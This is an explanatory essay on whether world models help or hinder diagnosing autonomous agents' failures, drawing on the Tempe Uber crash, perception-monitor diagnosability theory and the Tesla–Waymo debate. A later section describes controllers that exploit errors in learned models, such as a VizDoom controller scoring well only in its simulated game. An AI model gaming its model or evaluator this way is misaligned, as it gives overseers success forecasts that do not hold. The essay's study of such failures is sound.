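# Does an internal world model make an agent's failures easier or harder to diagnose?

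## Reactive policies, world models and what it means to diagnose a failure

An autonomous agent, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a program that books travel, repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Some agents go straight from observation to action. Others contain a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next given the present situation and an action, and they choose by comparing predictions. Engineers mostly compare the two designs on performance, but the designs also differ in the evidence available to an investigator after a crash or a botched task. A world model can supply a record of what the agent expected, which could help explain the failure, but it is also one more part that can be wrong. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more.

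### A delivery robot in a closed corridor

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a stockroom to an office. The trip takes 40 seconds through a short corridor and 70 seconds by a longer route. One morning a maintenance crew puts a barrier halfway along the short corridor. The robot drives in anyway, stops at the barrier and stays there until someone fetches it.

In one version of the story, the robot runs a reactive policy, a neural network that takes the camera image, range-finder readings and destination and outputs wheel speeds without explicitly predicting where they will lead. In the other, it runs a model-based planner, which keeps a map, estimates the robot's position on it, predicts how each route will go and picks the best. Both logs contain the images, readings, destination and wheel speeds. The planner's log also contains the map entry for the corridor, the position estimate, the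 routes it compared, their scores and a second-by-second forecast of the robot's position.

| What went wrong | Reactive policy's log | Planner's log |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors missed the barrier | No barrier in the images or readings | No barrier in the images or readings |
| The sensors caught the barrier but the agent did not register it | Barrier in the images, command to drive on | Barrier in the images, map entry still "open" |
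| The agent had its own position wrong | Barrier in the images, command to drive on | Position estimate in a different corridor |
| The agent predicted that it could get past | Barrier in the images, command to drive on | Map entry "blocked", forecast of the robot passing through |
| The agent scored the routes badly | Barrier in the images, command to drive on | Map entry "blocked", forecast of a stop, best score all the same |
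| The wheels did not follow the command | Command and wheel motion disagree | Command and wheel motion disagree |

With the reactive policy, an investigator can tell a sensor fault from a motor fault, and either one from the four causes in between. The investigator can't tell those four apart, because they leave identical log entries. Some of them may not even be distinct events inside the network, which need not contain anything like a position estimate or a route score. With the planner, each of the four leaves a different trace.

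The table overstates the planner's advantage, though, because this planner's map consists of entries that people can read, and someone logged them. A stale entry also shows where the fault lies but not why it occurred. The vision software may have missed the barrier, or the update may have been lost on the way to the map. An investigator who still has the reactive network can also go beyond the log by feeding the network the same image with the barrier painted out and checking whether the command changes.

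Logs of reactive policies can also mislead in a less obvious way, because a command may not be based on the image with the same timestamp. Many current robot policies output a "chunk" of movements from a single observation, typically half a second to two seconds' worth, according to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. While the chunk runs, the policy receives no new observations, and only the low-level motor controllers respond to a disturbance. If the barrier came into view mid-chunk, the log would show the robot driving at a visible obstacle even though the policy had not yet received an image of it.

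### State, action, reward, return and policy

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from scored experience. The definitions here roughly follow Zhu (2026), *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. The *state* *s* is the actual situation, including things the agent cannot perceive. An *observation* *o* is what the sensors deliver. If the barrier is round a bend, it is part of the state but not yet part of the observation. An *action* *a* is what the agent does, here setting a pair of wheel speeds. A *reward* is a number that scores one step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole task. A *policy* is the rule that maps the agent's task and its observations so far to an action or to probabilities over actions. A world model is an estimate of p(next *s* | *s*, *a*), the probability of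 each next state given the current state and an action.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per second and gains 100 on delivery. The short corridor takes 40 seconds if it is open, for a return of 60, and the long way round takes 70 seconds, for a return of 30. A robot that meets the barrier after 20 seconds, drives back and goes the long way round needs 110 seconds, for a return of −10. A planner whose map shows the corridor as open compares 60 with 30 and chooses the corridor.

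If the map now includes a 20 percent chance that the corridor is closed, the short route is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−10) = 46 on average. That is still well above 30, and the short route remains the better choice until the chance of closure passes about 43 percent. If 20 percent was a fair estimate, a planner that drives in and meets the barrier has had bad luck, and no part of it is faulty. An investigator can establish this only by knowing the probability the agent used, which the planner's log can contain but the reactive policy's log does not.

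### Where the world model sits

"Has a world model" covers several arrangements, and for an investigator the useful distinction is when the model runs.

At one end are agents with no separate world model. These include most vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. Google's RT-2 and the open-source OpenVLA, for example, learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. They may well have learned a good deal about how objects behave. But *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a policy can pick a good motion without revealing what change the motion is expected to produce, what conditions it depends on or why a nearby alternative would be unsafe.

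Other agents use a model in training and then act without consulting it. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, the agent learns a model from experience and then practises on transitions generated by that model. Dreamer, a more recent family of algorithms, trains its policy on large numbers of imagined rollouts. A *rollout* is a sequence of steps produced by running a policy, in the world or inside a model. When Dreamer acts, its policy still reads an internal state that the model's encoder has built up from past observations, but it imagines nothing ahead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a policy trained this way can keep the biases of its imagined experience after it has stopped querying the model. For example, if barriers tended to disappear in the imagined building, the delivery robot would drive at a real one. Its log would look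 like the reactive column of the table, and the faulty part of the model would be stored on a training server. Unless someone kept that part, the cause may be impossible to find.

Planners in the full sense query the model while they act. In model-predictive control, the agent uses the model to predict the results of many candidate action sequences, each perhaps ten steps long. It carries out only the first action of the sequence with the best predicted result, then observes again and repeats the process. Tree search, which DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero uses, explores branching sequences instead. Both methods produce new forecasts at every decision, for the actions the agent rejects as well as the one it takes. Search also tends to favour actions that the model is wrong about, a problem known as model exploitation.

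World action models (WAMs) are robot policies trained to generate future video along with the actions that go with it. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting that job, as Zhu shows (*h* is the history so far, *o′* the next observation):

p(*o′*, *a* | *h*) = p(*a* | *h*) · p(*o′* | *h*, *a*) = p(*o′* | *h*) · p(*a* | *h*, *o′*)

Under the first split, the system chooses an action and then predicts its consequence. Under the second, it predicts a future and then works out which action would lead there. The two products are equal, but the forecasts mean different things. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that when a system of the second kind learns only from demonstrations, the future it predicts is the one that usually followed when the demonstrators were in control. A delivery robot of this kind might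 predict a smooth run down a clear corridor simply because every demonstration ended that way, and its prediction would not show what happens if the robot drives on. Other WAMs generate video and action simultaneously, and *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) explains that only a shared internal representation keeps the two in agreement.

Some WAMs do not forecast anything once deployed. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, count four designs. In one of them, video prediction is only an extra training task, so engineers can remove the video branch before deployment. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which goes straight to the action, though according to *iWAM* (2026) it does worse on unfamiliar tasks than a version that generates the future first. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts GR-1, which needs to output only actions at run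 time, with Cosmos Policy, which uses its predictions to evaluate candidate actions. Liang and colleagues use the term WAM more narrowly, for models that make the outcome of an action explicit, which would seem to exclude Fast-WAM in operation. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether a forecast exists.

Finally, language-model agents can express their world model in words. A language model trained on records that alternate observations and actions learns to continue both, so the same network can propose an action and describe its result. Some web agents, such as WebDreamer, use a language model as a separate simulator that describes what a click would lead to. Others write their expectations into a plan as they go. Zhu cautions that a model can continue such records plausibly and still be unreliable about unfamiliar actions or long sequences. A written plan may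 also have no influence on the action the agent takes.

### Legible and latent state

Robotics had a version of this argument long before neural networks became dominant. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972, built a model of the world from sensor data, planned on the model and then carried out the plan, an approach later called sense-plan-act. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks proposed to drop the central model and build robots from layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors to motors, under the slogan that the world is its own best model. He also argued that engineers could test such robots layer by layer. He still allowed for partial models of the world, in a reply quoted in the historical study *Intelligence without Representation*. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes a trade-off that fits the corridor well. A stored model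 causes trouble when it no longer matches reality, and a robot without stored state cannot make that mistake. But such a robot depends entirely on its sensors, which miss things. It may hit a wall that has vanished from its sonar because the sound bounced off at an angle, whereas a robot with a memory would have assumed that the wall was still there.

Shakey's model was *legible*, meaning it consisted of quantities people can read. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reproduces the model. It contained statements in formal logic about rooms, doors, objects and the robot itself, with each door stored as open or closed. It also had a grid for each room, which the route planner used to check whether a path was known to be blocked, known to be clear or unknown. An experimenter could type a query at a teletype to list everything the model placed in a given room. For investigating the closed corridor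 case, this is about the best access one could have.

Most learned world models have *latent* state, a list of numbers shaped by training that have no assigned meaning. Zhu warns against confusing it with the true state. An encoder that turned every situation into the same constant would make the next latent state perfectly predictable but contain no information, so a low prediction error does not show that the latent state contains anything useful. Wang and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that matters for safety. If barriers never affected the reward in training, the model might use the same latent state for an open corridor and a closed one. An investigator who searched the latent state for the barrier would find nothing, and would then have to decide whether the information was missing or the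 search had been poor.

Many systems fall in between. A model that predicts video produces output people can inspect, though a realistic picture can hide a physical mistake. A model that predicts which parts of space will be occupied is easier to check, but it inherits any error in the detection and tracking that feed it. A legible state can still be false, but legibility makes it possible for someone to notice the error.

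### Four jobs called diagnosis

People use "diagnosis" to mean at least four tasks: detecting that something has failed, locating the faulty part, explaining why that part was faulty, and repairing it. The same agent can be easy to diagnose in one of these senses and hard to diagnose in another.

Detecting a failure often requires no world model. Gat asks that a robot's low-level control routines "fail cognizantly", meaning that they may fail but should always detect when they do, so that other parts of the system can recover. For the delivery robot, a timer that raises an alarm after thirty seconds without movement would be enough.

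Locating the fault is harder because an early error can cause later ones. Wang and colleagues divide an agent with a world model into six stages: observations, state and memory, prediction, evaluation and planning, control, and feedback. They propose looking for the earliest point where something went wrong. In their example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle, its internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. The prediction was false and the plan was dangerous, but both may have been reasonable given the state they started from. They also warn against blaming an adequate predictive model for a collision when the fault lay in the safety cost or in the step that turns a plan into commands. Here, *diagnosability* means whether the available records are enough to tell such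 cases apart. It depends on logging as much as on design, so Liang and colleagues propose a "Trace Card", a replayable record of the information the system had, what it tried to do and what happened as a result.

An explanation has to go further back, to the lost map update or the gap in the training data, and it usually has to support a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists this as an advantage of models that take actions as input, since they can predict what would have happened if the agent had turned left instead of right. That prediction is only as accurate as the model, which may itself have caused the failure.

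An agent can recover from a failure without diagnosing it. After each step of a plan, Shakey's software checked whether the conditions required by the rest of the plan were true. If not, it went back to an earlier step or made a new plan. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that a mismatch could come from the robot's world model, its motors and wheels, or both. The software did not try to find out which, and it assumed that the sensor reports were correct, so it could recover a run and leave the fault in place for the next one. Similarly, Wang and colleagues observe that a modern safety filter that blocks dangerous commands can prevent harm while the defect that produced the commands goes undiagnosed.

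Disagreement about world models and diagnosis is mostly about locating and explaining failures, and there are three views. The first is that an explicit model makes failures easier to trace, because an investigator can compare what the agent expected with what happened. The second is that a learned model introduces its own faults, which are hard to see and easily mistaken for faults elsewhere. The third is that a policy without an explicit model is less opaque than it looks, because researchers can examine its internal workings directly.

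## The view that an explicit model makes failures easier to trace

The case for explicit models starts from ordinary engineering practice. When a complicated machine misbehaves, engineers test its parts one at a time, which works only if the parts have known jobs. The delivery robot's map has a known job, so an engineer can stand in the corridor and compare the map entry with the barrier without running the route planner. The engineer can also correct the map by hand and run the planner again. If the planner still picks the blocked corridor, the map was not the only problem. A reactive network has no agreed point between registering the barrier and setting the wheel speeds where an engineer could make a similar correction.

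An investigator can also check a recorded prediction against what happened. If the planner's forecast put the robot beyond the barrier at second 25, but the robot was in front of it at that time, then something that went into the forecast was wrong. A wheel-speed command contains no prediction to check, so the investigator needs a separate standard for what the robot should have done to judge whether the command was a mistake. Engineers have long diagnosed other machines by checking them against predictions. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a method by De Kleer and Williams that compares a system's measured behaviour with its predicted behaviour, then searches for the smallest set of broken components that would explain the difference.

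Finally, an investigator can use an explicit model to predict what would have happened under a different action, though the prediction may be wrong if the model is faulty.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

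Uber's software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), then classified each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It usually assigned an object a goal based on its class, assuming, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would keep going along that lane. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path, and if that path crossed the car's own, the planner changed course or speed. This model of the surroundings was legible but limited. It predicted where other road users would go, but the NTSB describes no prediction of how they would respond to the car.

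Two rules in the prediction stage mattered. Whenever an object's class changed, the software predicted its path without using its earlier positions. The software also gave no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, outside the car's path | None |
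| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it on the right |
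| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency, braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, plan for a gradual slowdown |

The woman was walking across the road, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving and predicted that she would stay put. When it kept a class long enough to build up a history, it combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel alongside the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

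The software decided to brake late, and another rule then delayed its response. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or an increase in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. If braking within those limits still could not prevent a crash after the second had passed, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

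A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash, when it needed about 27 metres to stop even with the full permitted braking applied instantly. At 2.5 seconds before the crash, it had about 48 metres left and needed about 42, including the time to build up the braking. Ignoring processing delays, a correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would have let the car stop within Uber's own limits. The braking rules made the end of the sequence worse, but by then bad predictions had already left the car too little distance to stop.

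### What the logged objects and paths added

Suppose Uber's car had run a reactive policy and logged only sensor data and commands. The radar and lidar data would still have shown the woman several seconds before impact, so investigators could have ruled out that the sensors missed her. They could not have told from the log whether the software had failed to pick her out of the data, had mistaken her for something harmless or had predicted the collision and kept going. The classes and paths that the car actually logged show that the software tracked an object where she was until the crash, but predicted the wrong path for it.

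The logged plans also explain why the car slowed slightly before the emergency, from 44.8 mph to 43.2. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had generated 3.6 seconds before impact. From a graph of speed alone, an investigator could have mistaken this for a late reaction to the woman.

Uber's repairs follow the same sequence. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a more technical document from the same investigation, the company changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash and not prevent it, and raised the limit on jerk, the rate at which braking can increase, to 20 metres per second cubed. Engineers could make these specific changes because they knew which stage had produced which error.

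However, the log was not enough on its own to diagnose the failure. It shows predictions reverting to "standing still" after each change of class, but investigators also needed a description of Uber's design to know that a rule was responsible. The timeline also doesn't show why the class kept switching. Investigators relied on Uber for the records, too. The NTSB could check the speeds against Volvo's control units, but Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which might have kept a separate record of the hazard, was switched off and recorded nothing.

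The crash also tests the claim that an explicit model can show what would have happened otherwise. The NTSB obtained two such answers. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version classed the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. According to Uber, the software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the time of that impact. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had disabled. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations on her movements and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Uber's replay included software changes beyond those listed, so it does not show which change made the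 difference.

The companies got their answers from recorded sensor data and a simulator outside the car, not by querying the predictions of the software that crashed. Those predictions were the problem, and querying them would have returned a bicycle travelling harmlessly along the next lane. Engineers can also use recorded data and a simulator with a reactive policy. The explicit stages did make the replay more informative, since Uber could report a class and a predicted path as well as the braking. But on this evidence, the ability to ask "what if" is the weakest of the three arguments for an explicit model.

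The record also did not settle who was responsible. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Video from inside the car shows her looking down from 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before, nearly the same period in which the software was mispredicting the pedestrian's path. The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Its findings include Uber's failure to manage the known limits of its classification and path prediction, but it did not name the faulty prediction as the probable cause. Investigators had a readable account of the software failure and still judged the human and organisational failure more important.

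### How many faults can a set of modules identify?

At Tempe, people examined the records afterwards, knowing that something had gone wrong. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, at MIT, studied whether a car's modules could check one another while it drives, and how many simultaneous faults those checks could identify. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), they adapt a theory that Preparata, Metze and Chien developed for computers with many processors.

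The theory represents the system as a *diagnostic graph*. Each node is a module, and an arrow from A to B means that A tests B, for instance by checking whether B's output is consistent with its own. Each test returns pass or fail, and the full set of results is called a *syndrome*. The theory assumes that working modules give correct test results, while faulty modules may give any result. A graph is *t-diagnosable* if every possible syndrome identifies all the faulty modules, provided there are no more than *t* of them. A graph with *n* modules has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

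- *n* ≥ 2*t* + 1.
- At least *t* other modules test each module.
- For every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* modules tests more than *p* modules outside the group.

Take a car with a camera detector, a lidar detector and a radar detector, each of which compares its list of obstacles with the other two. The possible results look like this:

| Faulty detectors | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
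|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar, with the same error | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar, with different errors | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

If at most one detector is faulty, the pattern always identifies it. The pattern doesn't reliably identify two faults. If the camera and lidar detectors both miss a pedestrian, the results are the same as if the radar detector had falsely reported one. A monitor that looks for the smallest set of faults consistent with the results would identify the radar as faulty, even though it was the only detector working. If the camera and lidar make different errors, all three comparisons fail, which shows that at least two detectors are faulty but not which two. Identifying any two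 faults takes at least five modules, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Detectors that share components are more likely to fail together. Antonante and colleagues (2022) give a similar example of two object classifiers trained on similar data. Both may assign the same wrong label, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The theorem is still true, but its condition of at most *t* faults fails more often. Suppose each of the three detectors fails independently in 1 percent of scenes. Two or more will fail together in about 3 scenes in 10,000. If the camera and lidar detectors instead share a component that fails in 1 percent of scenes and takes both down, double faults occur in at least 1 scene in 100, more than thirty times as often. An investigator who assumed the three detectors were independent would greatly underestimate how often the one-fault guarantee doesn't apply.

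Adding modules does not necessarily help either. The 2020 paper analyzes a system of eleven modules that estimates a car's position from satellite signals, lidar, cameras, motion sensors and a map. Based on the number of modules alone, the system might identify up to five simultaneous faults. But one module has only two others testing it, which lowers the maximum to two. The third condition lowers it to one, because a group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group.

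Tests that compare successive moments can make more faults identifiable. In one example from the 2020 paper, tests on three modules that each report 100 times a second can identify one fault at any instant, while consistency tests linking three successive snapshots can identify three. The practical gain is smaller, because the theory counts a module at each instant as a separate node, so one sensor that stays broken for three readings accounts for all three faults. Still, a check over time would have been very relevant at Tempe. The 2022 paper cites a test that requires an object classed as a cyclist with more than 70 percent probability to remain classed as one, with more than 60 percent probability, for the next five frames. The published timeline doesn't include such probabilities, but any test for a stable class should have failed repeatedly in the last five seconds.

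In the 2022 paper, the researchers also tested the method on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator that supplies the true positions of obstacles. They monitored three detectors and the module that merges their results. For each of the six pairs of outputs, they wrote three tests, for missed or invented obstacles, positions more than 2.5 metres apart and mismatched classes. They report that some of their monitors identified faults more accurately than standard baselines, typically in under five milliseconds, and gave enough warning to stop the car in realistic scenarios. The simulator let them score the monitors, because on a real road nobody has a complete list of which modules are failing.

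This work supports the conclusion that a world model helps diagnosis if something else can test its predictions, such as a second predictor or the next observation. That differs somewhat from the conclusion people usually draw from Tempe. The method treats each module as a black box, so the detectors can be neural networks that nobody understands, as long as other modules can check their outputs. A single learned model that nothing tests adds a possible fault and no way to identify it. A policy with one output and no intermediate results is even harder to diagnose, since its graph has a single node. Experiments test how much an explicit record helps in practice, using people who read planners' search trees and robots that compare forecasts with outcomes.

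### Tesla and Waymo disagree

The two best-known American self-driving companies have argued about this in public. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), said that Tesla had used a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". Tesla now uses one large *end-to-end* network that turns camera video and other sensor data into steering and acceleration. This is roughly a reactive policy, although Elluswamy says the network can also reason in words before acting when it needs to.

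Elluswamy's reasons for the change concern driving quality and engineering. Programmers found it hard to write down what people want from a driver. For example, a car may meet a large puddle that it can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. A person can see that the lane is clear and the detour sensible, but a rule that weighs puddles against oncoming lanes is hard to write. The modular system also lost information, especially about uncertainty, when perception passed its results to planning. Finally, a single network runs in a predictable time, which matters in a moving car. None of these reasons contradicts the claim that modular systems are easier to debug; Tesla decided that the single network's advantages mattered more.

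Elluswamy says Tesla's engineers can still inspect its network by prompting it to output a three-dimensional reconstruction, a list of objects or an explanation in plain language. They also replay old failures in a learned simulator to see whether a newer network does better. In a written version of the talk, translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Elluswamy accepts that debugging an end-to-end system can be difficult but says these intermediate outputs keep it from being a major problem in practice.

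These outputs differ from Uber's log because Uber's planner took the list of objects and paths as its input, so an error in the list carried over into the decision. Elluswamy calls everything except the control actions "auxiliary". If Tesla's network can produce a correct list of objects and a bad steering command from the same video, the list shows only that the information was available somewhere in the network, not that the command depended on it.

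Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, argues that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures" because people cannot easily see how they reach decisions. Its August 2026 blog post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, also says that large numbers of specialised modules became impossible to maintain, and that the company moved to fewer, larger models. A separate onboard system checks every trajectory the models propose against physical limits and traffic laws.

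Waymo's design is closer to Tesla's than the argument suggests. According to Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the company trains its main model end to end, and the model's components pass learned numerical representations to one another. The model also produces structured outputs, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which Waymo uses for safety checks, simulation and evaluation. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains how this helps with diagnosis: engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the perception component identified all of it, as with the delivery robot's map. But a correct list of objects would not rule out an error in the learned representations, which also feed the component that generates the trajectory.

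Both companies have a financial interest in the answer. Waymo is urging the industry and its regulators to adopt safety standards that, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, play to its biggest advantage, a long head start in testing and driverless miles. Tesla's share price depends partly on optimism about its self-driving project, and Understanding AI suggests that Tesla may be playing down how modular its system is for marketing purposes. Elluswamy's concession about debugging therefore deserves more weight than Waymo's criticism, because it comes from the company that gave up the modular approach. But it is still an engineer's recollection, and neither company backs its position with a measurement, such as how long engineers took to find comparable faults under each design.

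### Crash investigations in 2025 and 2026

The obvious comparison with the Tempe investigation would be an equally detailed investigation of an end-to-end system, but the recent US inquiries into Tesla's self-driving software do not yet provide one. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. But *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026, Associated Press) reported that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB had not finished its investigation in mid-July, according to *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (Newsradio 600 KOGO, 2026).

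The important question in the Katy crash was whether the driver or the software was controlling the speed. With any design, investigators can determine this from a record of the pedal and the software's status, just as they can use the delivery robot's log to tell a motor fault from a fault upstream of the motor. Some failures involving end-to-end systems are therefore easy to locate, but this one was easy only because it apparently lay outside the network.

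The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is running broader inquiries. Condon describes one that began after crashes in which Tesla's software failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. In 2026 the agency moved it to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Another, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while running the software. These inquiries group failures by driving conditions and outward behaviour. That may be enough to justify a recall, but it does not show whether, in a particular crash, the network failed to register the fog or registered it and gave no alert.

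## The view that a model adds failures that are hard to see

At Tempe, the software made wrong predictions about a path the car was already following. A planner that searches among many actions can fail in a worse way. It looks for actions with good predicted outcomes, but a prediction can be good because the action is good or because the model is wrong about it. The more actions the planner compares, the more likely it is that the top one scored well because of a model error. This is called model exploitation. It is the main reason for thinking that a learned world model makes failures harder to understand, because the search steers the agent towards the model's errors while the log records predictions of success.

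### How a search finds the errors

Suppose engineers replace the delivery robot's map with a model learned from a month of recorded trips. The robot always slowed down for corners during that month, so the model has no data on fast turns. It extrapolates from straight corridors and predicts that the robot can take a corner at full speed without losing time, when in reality the robot would slide into the wall. The planner compares a thousand combinations of route and speed. Plans that slow down for corners get accurate, moderate scores, but full-speed plans score far too high, so the planner chooses a full-speed plan.

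Every component has worked by the usual tests. The model fits its data, the planner found the highest-scoring plan, and the motors followed their commands. The forecast shows a fast, safe trip, and an investigator has to know what the robot can physically do to see that the trip was impossible.

The same thing can happen when a policy trains inside a model but doesn't plan when it acts. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a well-known early example. It uses a level of VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Using data from games played at random, Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each image and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would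 die. They then tuned a small controller by evolutionary search entirely inside the game simulated by these networks, and tested it in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it, which is impossible in the real game. The learned game only approximated the real one and did not keep the number of monsters right. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated that state.

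A setting called temperature controls how random the learned game is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the limit in the learned game but did no better than random moves in the real one. Raising the temperature made the learned game more random, which made it harder and made the tricks less reliable. The controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the learned one. An engineer who saw only the learned-game scores in the middle column would have chosen the controller with the worst real score. However, those scores come from five different versions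 of the learned game, so they aren't strictly comparable.

### Why the winning plan disappoints

This can happen even if the model is unbiased. Suppose that every plan open to a planner is truly worth 10 points, and that the model's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. For a plan picked at random, the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which here is the one with the largest error.

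| Plans compared | Average estimate for the winner | True value | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 10 | 6.5 |

The last column is the expected largest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for the last three rows), multiplied by 2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the project with the best estimate tends to fall short of it. Similarly, when a planner searches more thoroughly with the same model, its forecasts become less trustworthy.

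Engineers usually validate a model by measuring its error on recorded data held out from training. In this example, validation would show an average error of zero and a typical error of 2, no matter how many plans the planner compares. The problem is worse when errors are uneven. Suppose that 90 of 100 plans are familiar and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 10 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 6. The typical error over all 100 barely changes, at 2.1. But the planner now picks an unfamiliar plan about 98 percent of the time, and the model overrates the chosen plan by about 9 points instead of 5. If the validation data contain only familiar plans, the measured typical error is just 1.

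The example exaggerates the disappointment for two reasons. First, real plans differ in value, and the disappointment shrinks as their true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their original figures. If one of the 100 plans in the table is truly worth 16 and the rest are worth 10, the average overrating falls from 5.0 to about 2.4, though the planner still chooses a worse plan about a third of the time. Second, similar plans tend to share errors, so a thousand slight variations on one route do not give the search a thousand independent chances to find an overrated plan.

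Researchers call the wider problem objective mismatch. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that engineers train a model to fit recorded data, then use it to maximize a reward that its training did not include. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, reports that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

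### A collapse in the real game only

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured how badly checks inside a model can miss the problem. Kieto trained a model of a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and base. A policy trained only on imagined games of 1,400 steps inside this model, then played real games against the software's built-in opponent.

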